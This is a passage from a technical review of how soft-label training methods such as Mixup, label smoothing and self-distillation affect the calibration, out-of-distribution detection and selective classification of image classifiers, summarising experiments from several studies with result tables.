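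At first they used this only at test time, blending each test image with randomly chosen images, decoupling the logits and averaging the results over 15 rounds. For ResNet-110 trained with Mixup on CIFAR-100, this cut ECE after scaling from 3.02% to 1.39%. But every prediction takes at least 15 passes through the network, and an ordinary ensemble of separately trained Mixup networks was more accurate for the same computation.

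Mixup inference in training moves the calculation to training. The network processes two blends of each pair, the equations recover the logits for $a$ and $b$, and the loss compares each with its own hard label. At test time the network needs one pass on the unblended image. Recovering the logits takes little computation, but processing two blends per pair should make each training step take roughly twice as much computation as in plain Mixup.

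The two weights must also differ substantially. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the formula for $f(a)$ can magnify errors in the logits tenfold, compared with less than twofold for 0.8 and 0.3. The main version of the method therefore keeps the gap above 0.5. It also blends and decouples inside the network as well as at the end. With ResNet-110, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of Mixup's on both CIFAR datasets. ECE after scaling was 0.78% on CIFAR-10 and 2.00% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.83% and 2.64% for hard labels.

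Outside CIFAR-100, the average improvement over hard labels was about 0.1 points or less. A simpler version that decouples only the final logits was worse than hard labels on Tiny-ImageNet. In the rerun by Bouniot and colleagues, Mixup inference in training gave 0.93% on CIFAR-10 and 2.39% on CIFAR-100, better than Mixup but worse than hard labels. The method seems more useful for keeping Mixup's accuracy with little loss of calibration than for improving calibration.

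Soft labels don't always make a network's confidence harder to correct after training. Bouniot and colleagues got better results with a version of Mixup that keeps the soft labels but blends similar images strongly and dissimilar ones only slightly. After scaling, its ECE was lower than that of hard labels on all three datasets, for example 1.11% against 1.82% on CIFAR-100.

### Label smoothing after correction

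*Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021), which shares two authors with the Mixup study, had already made the same case against label smoothing. Wang, Feng and Zhang trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts. They tried five smoothing strengths on each dataset and chose the one with the lowest ECE on the test data before correction.

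| Dataset | $\alpha$ | ECE, hard labels | Fitted $T$ | ECE, smoothed labels | Fitted $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.01 | 3.0% → 0.72% | 1.82 | 1.8% → 1.35% | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 6.4% → 0.95% | 2.51 | 2.7% → 2.54% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 | 19.5% → 1.35% | 2.19 | 2.3% → 1.37% | 1.04 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 20.8% → 3.11% | 4.18 | 5.9% → 5.22% | 1.06 |

Label smoothing gave much better calibration than hard labels before correction but worse calibration afterwards on three datasets, with CIFAR-100 practically a tie. The smoothed networks resemble network B in the opening example. Their average confidence is about right, so the fitted temperature is close to 1 and barely changes their confidence. Two other methods that discourage confidence showed a similar pattern, although a penalty on the size of the logits gave better calibration than hard labels on 20 Newsgroups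 after correction.

The best $\alpha$ before correction needn't be the best after it, but weaker smoothing also did poorly after correction. The appendix to the Mixup paper reports 18 comparisons after temperature scaling, using $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with two ResNets on three datasets. Smoothing had the higher ECE in 17 of them, and in the other its ECE was only 0.03 points lower. Unlike Mixup, smoothing also tended to worsen cross-entropy, which rose from 0.89 to 1.07 with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 at $\alpha=0.1$.

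To explain the damage, Wang, Feng and Zhang recorded when the network learned each training image, defined as the point after which it always classified the image correctly. Images learned late are presumably harder. In networks trained on hard labels, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed between images learned early and late. In networks trained with smoothing, they covered a narrow range and differed little between the two groups. The narrow range alone would be harmless because a temperature can widen it, but no temperature can separate groups that overlap. This pattern would be expected if smoothing lowers the largest logit most for predictions that are most likely to be correct, as the gradient analysis by Xia and colleagues suggests.

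Their results with histogram binning complicate this account. This method replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same bin, so it can raise some confidences and lower others. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the smoothed network's ECE to 0.94%, compared with 0.74% for the network trained on hard labels. Temperature scaling had left the smoothed network with an ECE of 2.54%, so most of that remaining error came from the shape of the relation between confidence and accuracy, which a more flexible method could correct. The lower ECE doesn't show that the smoothed network kept its information about hard images, because a network can have a low ECE without it.

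### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, which usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence. Suppose two networks give a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a cat, and a third gives cat 0.3 and dog 0.6. The networks' average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble's probability for cat is only 0.7 because the third network favors dog. Averaging therefore helps correct overconfident networks, but it adds to the underconfidence of networks that soft labels have already made underconfident.

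*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in wide residual networks trained with Mixup at $\beta=1$. It tested deep ensembles, which here average the predictions of four separately trained networks, and BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights. The table gives ECE without temperature scaling, including on artificially corrupted test images.

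| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | No Mixup | 1.8% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| BatchEnsemble | Mixup | 6.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | Class-adjusted Mixup | 1.2% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble | No Mixup | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Deep ensemble | Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
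| Deep ensemble | Class-adjusted Mixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |

Mixup raised accuracy in every ensemble but made ECE on clean images three to eight times as high. The deep ensemble with Mixup was 97.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.9 points of its 6.2% ECE, and the rest comes from underconfidence. Label smoothing also harmed calibration in CIFAR-10 ensembles, particularly at $\alpha=0.2$ and above. But on ImageNet, Mixup raised the ECE of a BatchEnsemble only from 2.0% to 2.1%, which is little evidence that it harmed calibration there.

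Class-adjusted Mixup switches Mixup on and off for each class. After every pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with average confidence for each class on held-out images. If accuracy is higher, the network is underconfident on that class and trains on it without Mixup in the next pass. Otherwise, it trains on that class with Mixup. On CIFAR-10, cars and ships received Mixup in less than 10% of passes, and cats and dogs in more than 80%.

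This kept nearly all of the accuracy and removed the underconfidence in BatchEnsemble. It only partly corrected calibration in deep ensembles, where the ensemble trained without Mixup still had less than half the ECE on clean images.

The main fault is too little confidence overall, so a temperature below 1 should also help. Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021), recommend averaging the networks' predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the average. Calibrating each network before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence further. When training data were scarce, their procedure could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble.

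### Held-out data and changes in the test data

A fitted temperature may be wrong if the inputs later change, which in principle favours soft labels. Temperature scaling's need for held-out data is a weaker argument for them, because fitting one number takes very few examples. In an experiment by Rahaman and Thiery with 1,000 training images, 50 held-out images were enough for temperature scaling to remove nearly all the differences between strengths of Mixup. Soft labels need held-out data too, since the best $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for calibration varies between datasets and has to be chosen. Changing it later means training again, a drawback of all training-time methods that *h-calibration* (2025) also points out.

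On corrupted images, a network's accuracy usually falls faster than its confidence, so a temperature fitted on clean images leaves it overconfident. Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to class-adjusted Mixup improved ECE on clean test images but not on corrupted ones. Without temperature scaling, Mixup is much better calibrated than hard labels on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, Bouniot and colleagues measured a calibration error of 14.3% with Mixup and 21.8% with hard labels. That comparison doesn't show whether Mixup would still do better if the hard-label network were also temperature-scaled.

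In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks whose test data come from a different source than the training data, such as mammograms from a different scanner. They compared hard labels with label smoothing at $\alpha=0.05$ and three other training losses, each with and without several corrections to confidence after training. After correction, no loss consistently gave better calibration on the shifted data than ordinary cross-entropy with hard labels.

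Without correction, the best choice for shifted data was label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, an extra loss term that rewards spread-out predictions. For models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of hard labels. Smoothing alone was less reliable, and the combination often made calibration worse on data like the training set. Label smoothing can therefore be useful when the model can't be corrected after training. Hard labels weren't consistently better after correction, which suggests that the harm from smoothing is less general there than the CIFAR experiments imply. The study didn't include Mixup, so it's unclear whether the same is true of Mixup.

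Changing the data used to fit the correction had a larger effect than changing the labels. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out set, about a tenth as many as the images it already contained. This improved calibration on shifted data for single models whatever the training loss, but sometimes raised ECE on unshifted data. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse, and fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked better. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first, which did give lower ECE on unshifted data in several of the tasks. Averaging last leaves the ensemble underconfident on unshifted data, but this offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift creates.

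## Controlled experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting mistakes

OOD detection and selective classification both depend on how a network ranks its inputs, so we can't infer soft labels' effect on either task from their effect on ECE. To measure the ranking directly, researchers train the same network with hard labels and with soft labels, then compare how well each version's scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, or correct predictions from mistakes.

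### Mixup on unseen classes and random noise

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained 16-layer convolutional networks on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using either Mixup or hard labels. They then tested the networks on ImageNet photographs from classes absent from the training data, and on random noise with the same mean and variance as the training images. The network trained with Mixup was much less confident on both than the one trained with hard labels.

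Lower confidence on OOD inputs doesn't necessarily help a detector, because confidence on familiar inputs may fall too. In this invented example, the detector uses the maximum softmax probability:

| Training | Familiar image 1 | Familiar image 2 | Unfamiliar image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Soft labels | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 50% |

Soft labels lower the network's confidence on the unfamiliar image from 0.85 to 0.70, but they lower it even more on the second familiar image. The detector therefore gets worse, even though the result on the unfamiliar image alone looks like an improvement.

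The STL-10 experiment also measured AUROC, so we can check whether Mixup improved the ranking:

| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Mixup, $\beta=0.4$ | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Hard labels with temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |

Mixup improved detection of unfamiliar inputs, slightly for unseen classes and greatly for noise. The network with temperature scaling was less confident than the Mixup network on the unseen classes, yet its AUROC was close to that of random guessing.

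However, the temperature scaling figures look doubtful. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute them to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but that alone wouldn't change how the inputs rank by confidence. Temperature can reorder inputs to some extent, but as it rises, the ranking approaches a ranking by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. That difference is usually a reasonable OOD score, so a drop of 24 points needs another explanation.

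Another test added increasing amounts of random noise to STL-10 images. The hard-label network's confidence fell at first and then rose again as the images became less recognisable, so a confidence threshold would have accepted some of the noisiest ones. The Mixup network's confidence fell gradually along with its accuracy. At a noise level that reduced the hard-label network's accuracy to chance (10%), the Mixup network's accuracy was still about 25%.

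These are good results for Mixup, but they come from one architecture trained on one small dataset. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so blending them may help more than it would on a larger dataset.

### AUROC and ECE as smoothing increases

Lee and Cheon trained a 40-layer wide residual network separately on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the strength of label smoothing. For each network, the OOD inputs came from five other datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of scenes. They don't name the OOD score, but they followed the published code for outlier exposure, so the score was probably the maximum softmax probability.

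As the smoothing strength $\alpha$ increased, ECE fell to a minimum and then rose. AUROC for OOD detection was lower than with hard labels at every strength tested, and it kept falling as $\alpha$ increased. At the strength with the lowest ECE, the network was better calibrated and more accurate than with hard labels, but worse at detecting OOD inputs. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once $\alpha$ passed this point.

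Someone who chose $\alpha$ by ECE or accuracy would therefore have made detection worse without noticing. Choosing it by accuracy could be especially harmful, because accuracy sometimes peaks at an $\alpha$ well above the point where ECE starts to rise. In the CIFAR-10 sweep by Zhou and colleagues, this peak was at $\alpha=0.4$.

The sweep is more convincing than a comparison at a single smoothing strength because AUROC falls steadily for all three training sets. But Lee and Cheon used only one architecture and plotted the results as curves without error bars, so small drops at weak smoothing are uncertain.

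### Changing one part of a training recipe

Label smoothing and Mixup are often part of a longer recipe, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Xiong and colleagues started from a basic recipe and added one element at a time, training an 18-layer network from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes each time. They tested seven additions:

- label smoothing
- Mixup
- random erasing, which blanks out part of each image
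- TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen transformation such as a change in brightness
- longer training
- a different weight decay
- averaging the network's weights over the course of training

With the maximum logit score, only label smoothing and Mixup reduced AUROC substantially. The others made little difference, including the two that alter images but leave the labels hard. This is good evidence against blaming data augmentation in general. The table gives the results for Mixup and for a recipe that combines all the additions, though with training kept as short as in the other runs:

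| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 86.4% | 87.0% | 46.9% |
| Basic with Mixup | 86.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% |
| Combined | 86.7% | 82.8% | 62.5% |

Mixup raised accuracy by half a point but lowered AUROC by three points. The loss is more noticeable at a fixed threshold. If FPR95 follows the convention of the OpenOOD benchmark, whose protocol Xiong and colleagues used, the threshold that caught 95% of OOD images also wrongly flagged 58% of familiar images instead of 47%.

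One possible explanation, from the earlier analysis of logits, is that both kinds of soft label shrank the largest logit proportionally more on familiar images. Xiong and colleagues suggest another reason that applies only to Mixup. The closer a blend of two training images was to half and half, the harder it was to distinguish from an OOD image by its largest logit. They argue that Mixup makes ordinary images harder to distinguish from blends, and therefore also from OOD images. This argument is plausible but indirect, because it uses blends as substitutes for OOD images.

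Mixup helped on STL-10 but hurt on ImageNet, and the choice of OOD score may explain part of the difference. One experiment used the maximum softmax probability and the other used the maximum logit score, which is more sensitive to changes in the size of the logits. The experiments also used different networks, image collections and OOD inputs, and neither tried both scores with and without Mixup, so we can't say how much of the disagreement comes from the score. The ImageNet result is probably the better guide for a large photograph collection because its task was more realistic and included several kinds of OOD photograph.

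### Nearest-neighbour scores

When Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a k-nearest-neighbour score, no single addition to the recipe changed AUROC by more than about one point. With the basic recipe, this score's AUROC was 86.5%, slightly below the maximum logit score's 87.0%. With Mixup, it should therefore be at least about 85.5%, while the maximum logit score's AUROC fell to 84.0%. So soft labels can change which score works best.

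In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that label smoothing improves nearest-neighbour detection. Building on the tight clusters that Müller and colleagues observed, they hypothesise that smoothing pulls the features of all images closer together, but does so faster for images of the same class than for images of different classes. If OOD images also move towards the training images more slowly than familiar images do, they become easier to detect.

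To test this, they measure how far an input is from its $k$-th nearest training example in each of $M$ layers. In layer $i$, call this distance $r_i(x)$ and its average over the training data $\bar r_i$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{r_i(x)}{\bar r_i}$$

A high value means the input is probably OOD. Dividing by the average cancels any contraction that affects all inputs equally, so only unequal contraction can change the score.

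Suppose a familiar image is 2 units from its nearest training example and an OOD image is 3 units from its nearest one. If smoothing halves the familiar distance to 1 but reduces the OOD distance by only a fifth, to 2.4, the OOD distance goes from 1.5 to 2.4 times the familiar distance. Bahri and colleagues prove that this ratio increases under certain conditions on the shape and density of the training data. However, the proof assumes that smoothing shrinks distances faster for familiar inputs, and the evidence for this assumption comes from distances measured in trained networks.

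Unequal shrinkage can therefore hurt a score based on logits and help one based on distances. Familiar inputs have larger logits and smaller distances than unfamiliar ones, so shrinking both more on familiar inputs brings the two groups' logits closer together but moves their distances further apart.

Bahri and colleagues trained small networks on five image datasets, with hard labels and with $\alpha=0.1$, and averaged the results over five runs. Smoothing raised the AUROC of their score in 26 of 31 pairings of a training set with an OOD set. The table gives some of the largest gains and some of the exceptions (Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters, and the CelebA network classified faces as smiling or not):

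| Training data | OOD inputs | Hard labels | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Omniglot | 98.0% | 96.0% |

On four pairings tested at several smoothing strengths $\alpha$, AUROC generally rose with $\alpha$ up to a point and then declined. The best $\alpha$ depended on the data.

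In both these results and those of Xiong and colleagues, smoothing does much less harm to nearest-neighbour scores than to the maximum logit score, but the two sets of results differ on whether smoothing brings a real benefit. Combining several layers doesn't explain the difference, because smoothing usually helped even when Bahri and colleagues used only the layer before the logits.

The size of the networks and the choice of data are more likely explanations. The networks had only a few layers and trained for 10 or 20 passes through the data. The one trained on CIFAR-10 was a poor detector even with hard labels, and scored house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 test images. The large gains came mostly from SVHN and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs of varied objects most resemble ImageNet, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.6, which is close to the result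 for 200 ImageNet classes. For a modern photograph classifier, it seems safer to expect little change in nearest-neighbour detection than a large improvement.

### Label smoothing and selective classification

Studies of selective classification report coverage, the share of predictions the model keeps, and risk, the error rate among the kept predictions. If a model keeps 10 of 100 predictions and one of those 10 is wrong, coverage is 10% and risk is 10%. Risk should fall as coverage falls.

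Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, changing only $\alpha$ between runs of each. They left out Mixup because it also alters labels. They did the same with a network that assigns a class to each pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They ranked every network's predictions by maximum softmax probability.

When no predictions were withheld, label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate on ImageNet. As more predictions were withheld, the smoothed networks soon had higher error rates than the hard-label ones, and stronger smoothing did more harm. When Xia and colleagues limited the error rate on ImageNet to 1%, the smoothed networks had to withhold nearly every prediction. In one street scene, the smoothed and hard-label networks both misclassified part of a pavement as road. The hard-label network assigned low confidence to that area,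 but the smoothed one assigned very high confidence.

They then mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they made more mistakes on the sketches. At 10% coverage, each network kept its 9,088 most confident predictions, and the errors were distributed as follows:

| Network | $\alpha$ | Sketches kept | Error rate, kept sketches | Error rate, kept photographs |
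|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 559 | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Vision transformer | 0.1 | 859 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 1,161 | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | 0.3 | 1,470 | 20.0% | 3.3% |

With smoothing at $\alpha=0.1$, the ResNet-50 kept more sketches and misclassified a larger share of them, so the number of misclassified sketches it kept rose from 74 to 296. Its error rate on everything it kept rose from 1.8% to 5.2%. But smoothing lowered its error rate on the full mixture of photographs and sketches, so a test of accuracy alone would have favoured the smoothed network.

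The harm was smaller but still clear in the vision transformer. Architecture may not explain the difference, because Xia and colleagues trained the transformer with a different optimiser, designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

They found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a densely connected network on CIFAR-100, a network on film reviews, and simple networks on two tables of customer data. The last two experiments are less relevant to ordinary practice because they used $\alpha=0.6$, which turns a two-class label of 1 and 0 into 0.7 and 0.3.

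### Logit normalisation

Much of this damage can be repaired without retraining the network. Xia and colleagues used a method that Cattelan and Silva published in 2024, which replaces the maximum softmax probability with the score

$$\frac{\max_k\,(z_k-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_{k}|z_k-\bar z|^{p}\right)^{1/p}}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. They tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 for $p$ and chose the one that gave the lowest average risk across all coverages on held-out data. The predicted class stays the same, so the method changes only which predictions the model withholds.

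The table compares two invented predictions among 1,000 classes, using $p=5$, the best value for their ResNet-50 at $\alpha=0.2$:

| Prediction | Largest logit | Second-largest logit | All other logits | Maximum softmax probability | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 8.76 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Predictions A and B both have a confidence of 0.75, but in A the remaining 0.25 is spread thinly across the other 999 classes, while in B most of it goes to one other class. Raising the logits to the fifth power makes the small ones negligible but leaves that class's logit large, so B gets the lower score.

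The normalised score tends to be lower when the maximum logit is larger. A smoothed network's mistakes tend to have larger maximum logits than its correct predictions of the same confidence, so the normalised score ranks them lower. Hard-label networks lack this difference, so normalisation helps them little.

Xia and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the score, provided the logits are all positive and not all equal. But the proof uses a version of the score that doesn't subtract the average logit. The formula above does subtract it, which cancels any amount added equally to every logit. The researchers point out that the average was already close to zero in their networks, and that in practice the few largest logits vary much more than the rest. Their measurements are therefore more persuasive than the proof. Among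 ImageNet predictions with similar confidence, the normalised score generally fell as the maximum logit rose.

Normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the hard-label ones on selective classification while preserving their slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet. It barely affected the hard-label networks. The normalised score isn't a probability, so calibrated confidence requires a separate correction. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on known classes, so their results don't show whether it would also improve OOD detection.

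### Mixup and failure prediction

Failure prediction is another name for ranking correct predictions above mistakes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether training methods known for better calibration also improve this ranking. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. AUROC here is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. The table gives the results for three of the networks:

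| Network | Data | Hard labels | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% |

Label smoothing did more harm than Mixup in every comparison, and both did more harm on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, Mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered AUROC by nearly four points. The pattern was similar on ImageNet with an 18-layer network.

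The result for Mixup on CIFAR-100 depends on the measure. Mixup lowered the average risk over all coverages in three of the four networks, for example from 6.7% to 6.5% in the DenseNet. This average depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because a network with fewer mistakes has fewer to reject. Zhu and colleagues also report the average risk after subtracting the lowest value possible at each network's accuracy. By this measure, Mixup made the ranking slightly worse in the DenseNet and the wide ResNet, so their lower risk came from higher accuracy. In the ConvMixer, the ranking also improved slightly. Mixup can therefore be a reasonable choice for selective classification on CIFAR-100, where its gain in accuracy may outweigh a small loss in ranking.

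A confidence threshold that kept 95% of the ResNet-110's correct predictions on CIFAR-10 also kept 45.0% of its mistakes with hard labels, 44.8% with label smoothing and 41.2% with Mixup. Soft labels therefore did no harm at this lenient threshold, so a user who withholds only a few predictions may notice no problem. Most of the loss in AUROC must come from stricter thresholds, which keep only the most confident predictions. This agrees with the ImageNet results of Xia and colleagues, in which smoothing did the most harm at low coverage.

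Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to underconfidence on correct predictions. The confidences of correct and wrong predictions overlapped more with label smoothing than with hard labels. They also found that Mixup and smoothing raised ECE on correct predictions alone, but this is little extra evidence for their explanation. Accuracy on that subset is 100% by definition, so its ECE only measures how far the average confidence is below 1. Any method that lowers confidence on correct predictions will raise it, whether or not the ranking of correct above wrong predictions gets worse.

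Temperature scaling slightly worsened the ranking when the temperature was fitted on held-out data, and even the temperature that worked best on the test data barely improved it. These small changes are another reason to doubt the huge drop in AUROC that temperature scaling seemed to cause on STL-10.

Calibration and ranking do not necessarily conflict. Zhu and colleagues improved both with a hard-label method that averages weights during training and seeks solutions insensitive to small weight changes. On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-110's AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and cut its ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%.

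### Why the two tasks can conflict

A network that is good at detecting unfamiliar classes isn't necessarily good at rejecting its own mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that OOD detection methods, like calibration methods, often make failure prediction worse. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the energy score, which is popular for OOD detection, was much worse than the maximum softmax probability at rejecting mistakes, and label smoothing made it even worse.

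Outlier exposure is meant to improve OOD detection, but it can make networks worse at rejecting their mistakes on familiar classes. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by adding outlier exposure to hard-label training. In a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, AUROC for rejecting mistakes fell from 88.5% to 86.4%. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, the share of mistakes the network kept rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC barely changed, but that share rose from 30.2% to 38.8%.

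They explain this using the ratio of the average distance between features within a class to the average distance between classes. Outlier exposure reduced this ratio, which they liken to the tight clusters that label smoothing produces. Tight clusters leave more empty space where OOD inputs can fall, which makes those inputs easier to detect. But a misclassified photograph usually lies close to the correctly classified ones, and tighter clusters make it harder to tell them apart. This could also explain why label smoothing can improve nearest-neighbour detection of unfamiliar classes in some networks while making mistakes harder to reject, although none of these experiments measured both effects in the same network.

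## Experiments with labels made from a model's own outputs or a teacher's

Label smoothing gives every cat photograph the same label, which is probably one reason it makes networks worse at ranking their predictions. Labels made from a network's predictions vary from photograph to photograph, so they might lower confidence without erasing the differences between images.

### Three ways to make the labels

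In ordinary distillation, the teacher trains first and then stays fixed while it labels each training image for the student. A photo of a typical cat might get a label of 0.97 for cat, while a photo of a fox-like cat might get 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for fox.

In self-distillation, the student can then label the images for a third network with the same architecture, and so on for several generations. In another version, a running average of the network supplies the labels during training.

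Online label smoothing, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, makes one label per class instead of one per image:

1. For the first pass through the training data, the soft label of every class is uniform.
2. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, its predicted probabilities go into a running total for that class.
3. At the end of the pass, dividing each total by the number of predictions in it gives the class's new soft label.
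4. In the next pass, every image of the class trains on the average of this soft label and the hard label.

Suppose the network classifies three cat photographs correctly:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Prediction 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 2.43 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| New soft label for cats | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
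| Averaged with the hard label | 0.905 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In the next pass, the model trains on every cat example with the label in the last row. This label gives dog more than four times as much probability as truck, whereas label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ would give dog, fox and truck 0.025 each.

If the network mistook a fourth cat image for a dog, giving "cat" a probability of only 0.30, that image would be left out of the average. Including it would lower the soft label's probability for "cat" from 0.81 to 0.68. Excluding misclassified images keeps wrong predictions out of the soft label, but it also makes the label's probability for "cat" higher than the network's average across all cat images.

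These labels stay soft only while the network fits them imperfectly. If it reproduced the last row exactly for every cat, the next soft label would give cat a probability of 0.905, and averaging it with the hard label would raise that probability to 0.9525. Its distance from 1 would halve with every pass until the label was practically hard again.

### Smoothing fitted to each image

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, describe self-distillation as a way to estimate each image's true class probabilities. The training set has only one label per image, so they combine it with a prior, which is an expectation about the image before looking at its label. The prior counts as $m$ extra observations, divided among the classes in the proportions $q'$. The best estimate is then

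$$\frac{q+m\,q'}{1+m}$$

where $q$ is the hard label. This is the general formula for a soft label, with $\alpha=m/(1+m)$. In label smoothing, $q'$ is uniform for every image, and $\alpha=0.1$ means that the prior counts as a ninth of an observation. In self-distillation, $q'$ is the teacher's prediction for that particular image.

One experiment tested whether fitting the soft labels to each image matters, using ResNets and DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species), with five runs of each. The labels were adjusted so that the true class had an average probability of about 0.85 under every method. Label smoothing gives every image exactly 0.85, while self-distillation might give a clear photograph 0.95 and an ambiguous one 0.7.

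All the soft labels lowered ECE compared with hard labels. Self-distillation generally lowered it much more than label smoothing did, and was also more accurate in every comparison between the two.

Beta smoothing takes less computation than self-distillation and needs no separate teacher. It draws random probabilities for the true class and gives the highest ones to the images on which a running average of the network is most confident. The wrong classes share the rest equally, so the labels differ from ordinary smoothed labels only in how much smoothing each image gets. In most experiments, its expected calibration error (ECE) compared well with that of self-distillation. Assigning the same random amounts without regard to confidence generally gave worse results, so the benefit seems to depend on giving more smoothing to harder images.

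Online label smoothing improves on ordinary smoothing less clearly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured ECE on CIFAR-100 with three ResNets. In the shallowest, ECE was 11.4% with hard labels, 3.4% with label smoothing and 2.9% with online label smoothing. In the two deeper networks, it was about 13% with hard labels, just over 2% with label smoothing and about 2% with the online method. ECE varied by roughly a point between runs, which is more than the difference between the two kinds of smoothing. The accuracy gain over label smoothing, 1.1 points on average, is more reliable.

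Both studies measured ECE without temperature scaling, so they don't show whether these labels would still beat label smoothing after it is applied. Labels fitted to each image are more likely to, because they preserve differences in difficulty between images that temperature scaling can't restore. Online label smoothing gives every image in a class the same label, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that it pulled images of a class into tighter clusters, as label smoothing does.

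### Softening only the teacher

A student's confidence depends heavily on whether the temperature is applied to both networks or only to the teacher. Hinton and colleagues divide both networks' logits by $T$ during training. A student that matches its teacher perfectly then has the same differences between logits, and so the same confidence at $T=1$. If the teacher's logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, both networks have a confidence of 0.83. But if only the teacher's logits are divided by 2 during training, the student learns to output a confidence of 0.58 at $T=1$.

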